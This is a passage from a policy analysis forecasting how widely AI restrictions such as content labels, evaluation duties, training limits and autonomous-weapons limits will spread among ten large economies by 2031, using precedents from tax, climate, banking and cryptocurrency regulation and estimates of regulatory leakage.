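The global minimum tax has had much the same history. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. If one country taxes them less, others may collect the difference. If a company earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, for example, another government can take roughly €10 million more, so the company saves nothing by being there and the haven loses that revenue. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025. The United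 Arab Emirates also raised its rate to 15% for such companies.

President Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating governments exempted American-owned groups from the rules that let foreign governments collect the difference, though these groups still pay any minimum tax a country charges on profits earned there. The mechanism that had overcome the resistance of small havens failed against the United States, the world's largest economy.

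### Whaling and human cloning

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from 1986, but its rules exempt any member that objects in time. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to reduce Japanese fishing in American waters. Within a few years, the United States had ended all foreign fishing there and could no longer use the threat. Japan kept whaling under a research exemption, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

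Neither country has a large economic interest in whaling. Their governments defend it as a tradition and a matter of sovereignty. The harm to other countries is mostly moral, so few governments would risk a trade war to stop the whaling. The holdouts have lasted forty years, but they have not become centres of a growing industry, because hardly anyone elsewhere wants to buy whale meat.

There has never been a binding worldwide ban on human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. UN negotiations failed because governments disagreed over whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal ban. Counting national laws would therefore show many holdouts, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

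Restrictions only partly explain the absence of human reproductive cloning. Cloning would be dangerous for mother and child, and no government expects to become richer or more powerful by allowing it. A country without a ban has almost nothing to gain from not having one, so other countries have no reason to press it to adopt one. This makes cloning a poor precedent for advanced AI, which many governments see as a source of wealth and power.

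### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU is now testing a penalty on outsiders in climate policy. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other products into the EU have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in making them. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. As with the minimum tax, a foreign government that adopts its own carbon price can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

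Europe's carbon border charge is much weaker than the tariff Nordhaus proposed, which would apply to everything an outsider sells. A country that exports little steel or cement to Europe will hardly be affected, and one that exports more can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge also starts small. Importers will buy their first certificates in February 2027, and it won't reach its full level until 2034.

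Some governments have moved in the expected direction. In 2025 Turkey passed a law that provides for an emissions trading system, and China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium. But China had been planning for years to add industries, and both countries had other reasons to act. India and Russia have attacked the charge as protectionist. The test will become more informative as the charge rises, especially if countries that export heavily to the EU adopt carbon prices sooner than similar countries that export less to it.

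### Which AI holdouts would last?

Whether holdouts persist depends largely on the restriction. If a country does not require labels on AI-generated content, the effects fall mostly on its own public. Companies may add the labels anyway because larger markets require them, much as companies adopted American accounting rules. A limit on training the most dangerous models belongs with money laundering in Simmons's scheme, because a country could profit by refusing the limit while everyone else shared the risk.

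The United States and China are the hardest cases. Both have huge markets and frontier developers, and their rules on AI already differ greatly. Other countries could refuse to buy their AI systems, but they would have to give up the best models available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes these two countries the first members of its executive council and acknowledges that powerful states will join only if doing so serves their security and economic interests.

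*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that joining an agreement could serve a country's interests even if it has an 80% chance of winning a race to advanced AI. To take invented values, suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. The leader can expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 from racing, so it stays out. If the race also has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both sides, the expected value falls to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and joining is better. Concessions from the other side could also make joining worthwhile. The decision therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the leading governments believe the race to be. A government that considers the danger exaggerated will stay out, even if outside experts disagree.

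Both sides must also trust that they would catch cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to hold back and pay for monitoring. The chance of catching a cheating country is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the intensity of monitoring and w is the time that country needs to gain a decisive lead. Monitoring must be intense enough to deter cheating without costing more than the agreement is worth. In one example, compared with an open race, restraint is worth 1.5 more to each side and undetected cheating is worth 2.2 more, while each unit of monitoring costs 27. With these values, an agreement is possible only if a cheating country would need at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive lead. If growth in computing power shortens that time, an agreement that both sides would accept now may not be possible later. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries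 racing is also a stable outcome.

Small countries have a different incentive. A government that wants data centres and AI companies can advertise light rules, which become more attractive as other countries tighten theirs. But it usually depends on imported chips, foreign cloud companies and customers abroad. The United Arab Emirates, for example, needs American export licences for the chips in its new data centres. If the United States and China agreed on a strict rule and penalised countries outside the agreement, small AI havens would probably give way as quickly as Bermuda did. Without such an agreement, the pressure on them will be weak or come from only one of the two powers.

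### Autonomous weapons

Military AI gives governments the strongest reason to hold out, because a country that accepts limits alone may become weaker than its enemies. Ruben Brekelmans called this a "prisoner's dilemma" when he was Dutch defence minister, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States have refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI.

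Most governments want rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Fewer countries, though still many, support a binding treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) puts the number at around 100. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

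The decision fell to the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who met in Geneva that November. Their proposals became weaker in stages:

| Proposal | Negotiations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | 25 days in 2027 | Draft treaty text in 2027 |
| Peruvian committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft treaty text by 2028 |
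| Final agreement, 21 November | Two more years of talks | A possible accord by 2028, perhaps without legal force |

Countries accepted the chair's compromise on timing but not the commitment to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the loss of that commitment to American and Russian opposition, while the advocacy groups in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed mainly Russia. The convention works by consensus, so either country could have blocked a stronger text alone. Even if each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is only 28%.

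Support also shrinks as proposals become more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a UN committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A second resolution, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

Governments that want a binding treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. About 160 countries belong to that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could likewise gain many members quickly and then lose those that most fear a neighbour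 that hasn't joined.

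## How correlated will AI restrictions be?

No forecasting group seems to have estimated how many large economies will adopt each kind of AI restriction, so the ranges in the next table are judgements. Each range starts from the closest precedent and allows for the rules already in place. The ranges cover ten economies: the United States, China, the EU (counted once), India, Japan, the UK, Canada, Brazil, Russia and South Korea. A restriction in American state law counts as one for the United States.

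"On paper" means that an economy has an official rule, guideline or public commitment at the end of 2031, five years from now. "In force" means that the rule is legally binding and an authority enforces it. For model evaluation, even "on paper" requires a legal duty. Each range should have about a 75% chance of containing the actual outcome.

| Restriction | Closest precedent | On paper (of 10) | In force (of 10) | Likely holdouts |
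|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content and deepfake bans | Environmental policies in the 1990s | 7–9 | 3–5 | Japan, Canada |
| Protection of minors and users of companion chatbots | Age limits for social media | 5–8 | 2–4 | Japan, India |
| Transparency duties on frontier developers | Basel III in its first five years | 4–7 | 1–4 | India, Canada; the US if Congress overrides state laws |
| Binding model evaluation or licensing | Banks' own risk models under Basel II | 2–4 | 1–2 | US, UK, Japan |
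| Limits on training | Carbon pricing | 0–1 | 0–1 | Nearly all, above all the US and China |
| Limits on military use | The landmine treaty | 5–8 | 0–2 | US, China and Russia, for anything binding |

### How each range follows from its precedent

About five of the ten economies already have a rule on labels or deepfakes. The EU, China, South Korea and some American states require labels, and Britain has made intimate deepfakes a crime. During the 1990s, the average environmental policy spread from 46% to 78% of the 24 countries in the data. At that pace, six or seven of the ten economies would have a rule by 2031. Eco-audits spread about twice as fast, and at that pace eight would. The range is weighted towards the faster pace because labels are cheap and scandals like Grok's keep recurring. About half of existing bans on AI uses are binding, and when two countries both had a numerical environmental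 limit, the limits scored only about 45% for similarity. The range for rules in force is therefore roughly half the range for rules on paper.

Governments have been quick to copy each other's child protection policies, at least in their announcements. Within fifteen months of Australia's vote for a minimum age on social media, at least four other countries had moved towards age limits, and the European Commission has now proposed limits on AI companions for children. Research on the American states also points towards copying. Mallinson's *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?* combined 507 statistical models from 185 articles. It found that neighbours and ideologically similar states strongly influenced policies on moral questions, while regulatory policies depended more on politics at home. Protecting children from chatbots is more like the moral policies, and duties on AI developers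 are more like the regulatory ones. But few of the announced age limits are in force and the ages differ, so the second figure is much lower.

Basel III offers a precedent for how far transparency duties might spread in five years. By 2015, about five years after the Basel Committee agreed on it, 41 of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee had adopted at least one part. Only one had adopted the extra rules for globally important banks, presumably because hardly any of them had such a bank. Canada and Brazil have no frontier AI developer, so they too have little reason to write a law for one. The range still goes up to seven because the EU has written such a law anyway, and because large economies have more regulators than the typical country in the Basel data. The EU and three American states already have binding duties. The lower end of the second range allows for Congress overriding the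 state laws.

A regulator judging an AI model evaluation needs much the same skill as a bank supervisor checking a bank's risk model. Of the 71 jurisdictions that have adopted some part of Basel II, 19 (27%) let banks use their own risk models. China and the EU already require some form of AI model evaluation, though China's security assessment is largely about political content.

One survey suggests that two to four is about right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) in May and June 2026. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that at least one of the US, the UK and the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If the three are equally likely to act, the chance for each is 21% if they decide independently and 50%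 if they always act together. A single intervention is also easier than a standing duty to evaluate every model. Two days after the survey closed, the US government blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the models were already out.

Limits on training share a basic problem with carbon pricing because the costs are local and the benefits are global. More than three decades after the first carbon taxes, carbon pricing covers less than a third of the world's emissions, so five years is very little time for a limit on training to spread. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes efforts towards an agreement as still at a very early stage. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

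Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI before 2029, and about a 40% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050. Both forecasts predate the two governments' talks in autumn 2026. Older Metaculus forecasts concern any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, which is a lower bar. The chance that both countries would be party to one was 19% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024), while the chance that both would sign one was 35% by 2030 and 71% by 2040 (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). Part of the gap makes sense, because American presidents have signed treaties that the Senate never approved. But the two sets of forecasts come from different dates, and only 19 people had answered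 the question about signing.

The gap between what governments agree to and what they do is widest for military limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, but that was not a formal agreement either, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Japan, the UK, Canada, Brazil and the EU's members, or about half of the ten, joined the landmine treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons might eventually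 attract as many, but nobody has started negotiating one outside the consensus talks in Geneva.

### What the ranges imply for the correlation

We can turn the midpoints of the six ranges into a single correlation. Suppose each economy's chance of having a restriction equals the midpoint for that restriction (80% for labels on paper, for example) and the economies otherwise decide independently. Suppose also that we pick one of the six restrictions and one of the ten economies at random.

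| | Chance that another economy has it, if the first does | Chance if the first does not | Correlation (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 63% | 37% | 0.25 |
| In force | 28% | 19% | 0.09 |

The first correlation is close to those for environmental policies, which were 0.33 in 1990 and 0.22 in 2000. For rules in force, knowing one country's choice helps very little in predicting another's. Both true correlations could be somewhat higher, because shared shocks and copying make countries' decisions less independent than the calculation assumes.

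The correlations also depend heavily on which restrictions are on the list. Leaving out limits on training, which almost no country is likely to adopt, lowers the correlation on paper from 0.25 to 0.11. One country's rules mostly show which restrictions are popular everywhere, and a count of adopters would show that just as well.

### Policies that never spread

Most of the precedents are policies that researchers studied because they had spread, so they may make AI restrictions seem more likely to spread than they are. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured this bias. They cite a review of studies of 23 American state policies, which averaged just over 29 adopters each. To include policies that failed to spread, they studied interstate compacts, which are agreements with a set text that states can choose to join. Of 43 national compacts, 20 had ten or fewer members and only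 eight had 41 or more. Five had a single member and so had never taken effect.

Karch and colleagues then estimated the same model twice, once for the 19 compacts with at least 20 members and once for all 43. The influence of neighbouring states was more than twice as large among the 19, and the effect of a policy's complexity was more than four times as large. The bias went the other way for two other factors. The number of earlier adopters mattered almost twice as much in the full sample, and support from professional associations had a significant positive effect there but no visible effect among the 19.

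Compacts are not ordinary laws, so these ratios may not apply elsewhere. But almost half of the compacts reached no more than a fifth of the states, and that is a sensible starting point for an AI restriction that no large economy has adopted, such as a limit on training. It does not suit labels, which at least one large economy has already adopted. The low range for model evaluation assumes that complex rules spread badly, and the weaker effect of complexity is a reason to doubt that range.

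Publication adds another bias. Mallinson found signs that studies showing no influence from neighbours or ideologically similar states tend to stay unpublished (the "file drawer" problem), so the average effects in the published research are probably too large.

### Why the first few adopters are a poor guide

Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, show why a forecast would be unreliable if its model were fitted only to existing AI laws, without older precedents. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted. For each policy, they estimated a hazard model using only the early adoptions, then added the next year with an adoption and re-estimated it, repeating this until they had used the whole history.

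The estimated influence of neighbouring states varied widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and occasionally changed sign. It was statistically significant at some stage for only 22 of the 83 policies, and the significance often did not last. For state lotteries, the classic case in this field, the effect became significant early and stayed so. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant in only one early estimate. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it became significant, lost significance at around 40 adopters, and regained it by the 48th. The estimated influence of ideologically similar states was steadier in size, but its significance was just as erratic.

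Mallinson and Jansa used the same general model for every policy, without the policy-specific variables that a careful study of lotteries or shoplifting would include, which may explain some of the instability. They also studied only policies that nearly every state adopted, so their sample has the selection problem that Karch and colleagues described. But other published research has also produced unstable results. An early study found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when its two authors repeated the analysis with more adoptions.

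According to Mallinson and Jansa, early studies sometimes rely on only 8 to 12 adoptions. The EU, California, New York and Illinois are the only four jurisdictions that have adopted binding duties on frontier developers, which is too few to establish statistically whether such laws spread by geography, ideology or trade. The ranges therefore use existing AI laws only to set the starting point and take the pace from older fields.

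### Counting the EU once

Counting each EU member separately can make AI restrictions look far more uniform across the world than they are. Suppose the EU and three of the other nine economies have a restriction. If we count the EU once, the chance that two of the ten economies drawn at random both have it is 13%. If we count its 27 members separately, 30 of 36 countries have it and the chance rises to 69%.

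Counting the EU once removes this effect from the AI ranges, but not from the environmental precedent behind the first range. Environmental similarity rose from 3.5% to 56.1% in a sample where almost every country was in the EU or closely tied to it. Where no binding international standard existed, similarity reached only 45%. No international body can set binding standards for AI labels as the EU did for car exhaust. This is the main reason the range for labels stops at nine and the figure for label rules in force is so much lower.

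### Does rivalry make AI different from banking?

Banking regulators mostly wanted a stable financial system, whereas governments want AI for military and economic advantage over each other. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI systems' digital identities, cites research that treats this competition as a basic obstacle to cooperation. It also cites Lim, who found that AI rules were converging on safety and transparency but diverging in technique and international posture.

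Rivalry matters much more for some restrictions than for others. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Koonin separates rules on the use of AI from rules on its development. Limits on development are hard to verify, go against each country's self-interest, and hold back beneficial applications. Koonin concludes that some approaches to them would be counterproductive. These problems apply less strongly to rules requiring labels on AI-generated videos.

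China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the EU passed its AI Act, during a technological race with the United States. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China's rules on generative AI include checks on training data and model outputs mostly because these are the common-sense way to prevent misbehaviour. If so, rival countries can end up with similar rules without copying or trusting each other.

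Rivals can also cooperate on measures that require little sacrifice. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The summit produced no major breakthroughs. Rivalry therefore supports the very low ranges for training limits and binding military limits, but gives little reason to lower the ranges for labels or child protection.

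### A world elite or rival blocs?

The economist Robin Hanson expects much more uniformity. In *The World Forager Elite*, he sees most countries making the same choices on nuclear power, aviation, radio spectrum, human cloning and COVID-19. He finds this puzzling for nuclear power and aviation because, if dozens of countries compete, regulation in one of them should not be able to kill a technology, since the others would be more eager to develop it.

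Hanson thinks countries adopt similar policies because elites around the world talk to each other, reach a consensus and press authorities everywhere to follow it. A regulator who departs from the consensus gets much more blame if something goes wrong. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers who settle a dispute through gossip and then all go along with the result. He rejects the idea that regulators converge by finding the best policy, because the common policies often look wrong to him and can change everywhere at once without strong new evidence. If he is right, policy would vary far more over time than between countries.

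The average country had about 10 of the 40 environmental policies in 1980 and about 31 in 2000. In 2000 the United States had the fewest, 17, and Denmark had the most, 39, a gap about as large as the average country's increase over those 20 years. A typical pair of countries differed by less, so on this rough test the data fit Hanson's prediction fairly well. The school closures of March 2020 fit it better still, because governments closed schools within days of each other. In the full set of compacts, the total number of earlier adopters was important, which also fits a general consensus better than influence from neighbours.

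Hanson's own examples are less convincing, because he chose them for their uniformity. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* supports him on nuclear power, noting that American rules seem to have held back research worldwide and that new plants abroad still use designs from before 1970. But France went on to get most of its electricity from nuclear power while American construction stalled. Cloning is also a weak example, because no country expected to gain much from allowing it.

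Others expect governments to stay divided. *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk?* (2023) argues that bans and pauses on AI are largely futile because many nations will not agree to them. A more specific view is that AI rules will spread within rival blocs but not between them. This could resemble the pattern among American states, where DellaVigna and Kim found that shared party control is now the best predictor of which state will adopt a law next.

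If Hanson is right, most restrictions in the table should end up adopted by nearly all ten economies or almost none, and the number of adopters should change suddenly. If the world is splitting into blocs, the number should settle in the middle, with the countries dividing the same way each time.

So far, countries have aligned with different partners on different AI issues. South Korea borrowed its risk categories from the EU, but its computing threshold matches the one in American rules. The United States and Russia both opposed a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States and China both did not join the joint call that followed the break-ins by AI agents. On burdensome restrictions, the clearest division is between the strongest AI and military powers and everyone else, rather than between blocs of allies. Hanson's view fits emergencies and rules that impose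 little burden much better than it fits the rules on frontier AI, where even the EU and the United States differ widely.

### If the largest powers act, or after a disaster

*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* claims that once China and the US lead, the rest of the world will follow. The next table gives the chance, under three conditions, that one of the other eight large economies would have a restriction within five years. These figures are again judgements. The "disaster" is an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

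| | Evaluation duty on paper | Evaluation duty in force | Training limit on paper | Training limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US or only China has it | 15–35% | 5–15% | 0–15% | 0–10% |
| Both have it | 60–80% | 30–50% | 60–85% | 40–70% |
| After a disaster | 45–70% | 20–35% | 5–20% | 5–15% |

The first row resembles the present situation for evaluation, since China requires a security assessment and the US government does not. One country's example has little effect by itself, as in the carbon pricing model for Canada and the United States. A single power can achieve more by threatening penalties, as the United States did with foreign banks, but the other power would be the hardest country to threaten.

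If the United States and China had the same restriction, most of the other countries would probably follow. The two could deny them chips and market access, and a country without a frontier developer gives up little by accepting a limit on training. A training limit would be more likely than an evaluation duty to have force abroad, because Washington and Beijing would have strong reason to stop a third country from catching up while they held back, but much less reason to care whether Brazil's regulator tests chatbots properly. Their leadership explains only part of the high figures, though. The two would probably agree only if the danger had become obvious, and other governments would then have their own reasons to act.

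In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, compared with 35% among the general public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the disaster, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of about one in six for the next five years.

Most events of this size would probably lead to rules on the product or use involved. The forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, and a government can respond to either without limiting how companies train models. After the break-ins of summer 2026, governments issued statements and voluntary texts but no new binding rules. A disaster that killed many thousands of people would justify much higher figures than those in the last row, especially if investigators traced it to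 a frontier model's abilities and both Washington and Beijing accepted their findings.

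## How much activity moves to places with weaker rules?

If binding AI rules differ as much between the large economies as the ranges for 2031 suggest, companies and users will have some choice about which rules apply to them. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or changing its legal form, to fall under a weaker rule. Economists measure how far this undoes a restriction with the leakage rate:

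leakage rate = rise in the activity abroad caused by the rule / fall in the activity at home caused by the rule

If a rule cuts an activity by 100 units at home and 30 units reappear abroad, the leakage rate is 30% and the net cut is 70 units. A rate above 100% means the rule increased the activity worldwide. A negative rate means the activity fell abroad too, for example because foreign companies adopted a cleaner technology developed for the restricted market.

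The rate is easy to confuse with the share of an industry that leaves. If the country started with 1,000 units of the activity, the 30 units that moved are only 3% of the total. The rate also does not reflect any difference in harm between units at home and abroad. If each unit does twice as much harm abroad because nobody supervises it there, the rule prevents only as much harm as cutting 40 units at home with none moving abroad. If each unit does more than about 3.3 times as much harm abroad, the rule increases total harm.

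### Loans that changed hands

British bank regulators once set a separate capital requirement for each bank and adjusted it over time, which let researchers measure fairly directly how much lending moved to banks under other rules. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* that banks lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks in Britain, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more, and this made up for about a third of the fall.

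These loans stayed in Britain but moved to lenders under a different regulator, so "abroad" in the formula should include anyone in the country whom the rule doesn't cover. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to frontier developers with high revenue, so customers could avoid them by switching to a smaller company in the same city.

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked the loans and other foreign claims that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. These claims grew by an average of 2.9% a year. They grew about 1 percentage point faster when capital rules in the banks' home country were one standard deviation stricter, and about 0.8 points slower when the rules in the receiving country were stricter by the same amount.

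The receiving country's legal system mattered more than its bank rules. Bank flows grew about 6 percentage points faster where creditor rights were one standard deviation stronger, but only 1.2 points slower where disclosure requirements for banks' accounts were stricter by the same measure. Light rules also attracted much more money to countries that protected property and lenders well than to those that did not. Houston and colleagues could not fully rule out that governments had changed their rules in response to the flows. Their figures are also not leakage rates, because they did not measure how much lending each rule had prevented at home.

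Sometimes risk moves abroad while the volume of business hardly changes. In *When the cat’s away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell studied 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks own most of the banking sector. They compared towns within the same country, such as Czech towns dominated by a Belgian-owned bank and Czech towns dominated by an Austrian-owned one. Banks that faced tighter limits at home on sidelines such as insurance and securities had lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervisors were weak.

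In an earlier draft, Ongena and colleagues found that a firm without audited accounts was about 7 percentage points less likely to be refused a loan if its local banks came from a country with strict rules rather than lenient ones. The strictness of the banks' home rules made no difference for firms with audited accounts. The data did not show which bank each firm had approached, so the researchers inferred this from the branches in each town. An AI developer could similarly respond to strict rules by keeping its headquarters where it is and trying out its riskier products in other countries first.

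### Factories that mostly stayed

Climate policy has produced the most estimates of leakage, because a factory's emissions warm the planet equally wherever it is. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies, some modelling a policy in advance and others using data from after it began. Two OECD papers estimated leakage through international trade. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) covered 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, and *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* covered cement and steel plants. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) modelled a carbon tax in Denmark. The table adds the British banking result for comparison.

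| Restriction | Basis | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Climate policies in manufacturing (Hemmerlé and colleagues) | Trade data | Median 3%, average 14% |
| Carbon prices on cement and steel | Plant and trade data, with a rough final calculation | About 13% |
| British bank capital requirements | Lending data | About 33% |
| Emissions trading, 25 studies (Chen and colleagues) | Models | Average 27%, ranging from −8% to 90% |
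| Danish carbon tax | Model | About 70% |

The average in the first row is higher than the median because most sectors leak very little and a few leak a lot. Leakage was highest in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Denmark is an extreme case because it shares an emissions limit with the rest of the EU. If Danish companies need fewer permits, companies in other member states can use the spare ones.

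Leakage falls as more countries join. In the modelling studies, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. One of these studies found that the leakage caused by EU companies losing business to foreign competitors would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Measures against leakage, such as border charges, lowered the rate by about 9 points. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference, even though a higher price gives companies a stronger reason to move.

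Data from after these systems began show less leakage than the models predict. Chen and colleagues pooled the results on trade and found no significant effect. Multinational companies should be the quickest to shift production, because they already operate in several countries. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues examined the regional emissions of 1,122 of them from 2007 to 2014 and found no significant sign that the EU's system had pushed emissions elsewhere. Two Japanese systems had negative leakage, because companies also cut emissions at sites that the rules did not cover.

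Investment is the exception. Companies under the EU's carbon-pricing system and China's regional pilots opened more subsidiaries in places without a carbon price, especially in industries that need less heavy equipment. This happened in China even though the pilots' average price was only $5 a tonne. A company keeps using a steelworks it has already paid for, so a study that covers only a few years of production can miss a decision to build the next one abroad. AI companies replace their chips every few years, so they could move their computing abroad much sooner than a steelmaker could move its furnaces.

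Leakage has also been low partly because of how governments wrote the rules. The EU gave the most exposed industries many of their permits for free, which removed much of their reason to leave. The observed rates are therefore weak evidence of how much activity would leave under a strict rule without such concessions.

### Cryptocurrency exchanges moved, but did their customers?

Cryptocurrency businesses are closer to AI services, since they have few factories and sell online to the whole world. In 2017, China banned exchanges from converting ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and many closed or moved offshore (McGraw Hill, *Cryptocurrency Exchanges Scramble to Drop Chinese Users After Beijing’s Ban*, 2021). Other kinds of crypto companies left during a second crackdown in 2021.

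Binance, which became the largest exchange, left Hong Kong after the first ban and announced a move to Malta in March 2018. Disli, Abd Rabbo and colleagues (2022) report in *Cryptocurrency comovements and crypto exchange movement* that Malta's new legal framework for cryptocurrencies attracted Binance and numerous other companies. But a headquarters can move in name only. In February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said that Binance was not authorised to operate there and was not under its supervision.

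Fundraising seems to have moved too. In July 2017 the American securities regulator announced that many sales of new digital tokens fell under existing securities law. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted token sales by month in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. After the announcement, Europe gained about 14 more sales a month than the other regions.

This is weak evidence of leakage, and Sharma and colleagues make no strong causal claim. Token sales were booming everywhere, and a boom adds more sales in a region with a large industry than in Africa or Oceania, even if no company moves. The estimate also doesn't show how many sales the United States lost, so it provides no denominator for the formula. European countries also weren't simply laxer. Switzerland had published guidance on which tokens its financial laws covered, and some issuers may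 have gone there for legal certainty.

Feinstein and Werbach (2020), in *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, found essentially no sign that cryptocurrency traders had left or entered a jurisdiction after it took regulatory action. They looked for unusual changes in Bitcoin and Ethereum trading after dozens of such actions in China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The result is striking because traders can easily switch to an exchange in another country. But the margins of error were wide, so moderate shifts could have gone unnoticed. Most of the actions were also much milder than a ban, which forces traders out by closing their exchange. Traders have little reason to leave an exchange just because it now needs a licence.

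### What keeps activity in place

The banking, carbon and cryptocurrency studies suggest four reasons activity stays where it is. A company needs to be near its customers, or at least have legal access to them. The staff it needs may not want to move. It may own buildings and equipment it cannot move. It also needs courts that will enforce its contracts, which is probably why light bank rules attracted little money to countries with weak property rights.

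These ties also give governments some room to be strict. Regulatory competition did little to weaken written environmental standards, and one likely reason is that few companies would have left. But the ties differ greatly between industries, so an average leakage rate from manufacturing or banking is only a starting point for estimating the rate for AI.

### Developers that train or settle elsewhere

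How much an AI developer gains by moving depends on whether a rule applies where the developer works or where it sells. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to models offered in the EU, so moving training from France to Texas would not change them. To avoid them, the developer would have to give up its European customers, as Google did for a while with Bard. In 2024 Meta also withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that handle images as well as text. In such cases Europeans lose access to a product, but no activity moves abroad to escape the rule.

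Copyright rules can depend on where a model is trained. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in Britain for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped that part of its case during the trial in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy under British law. Nothing suggests that Stability AI had trained abroad to avoid British law, but the judgment showed other developers that the location of their servers can matter.

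Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. It probably moved more because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI, and to get access to foreign technology and customers, than because of Chinese rules on AI products. When Meta agreed to buy the company, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. A government can thus still claim authority over a company that has left.

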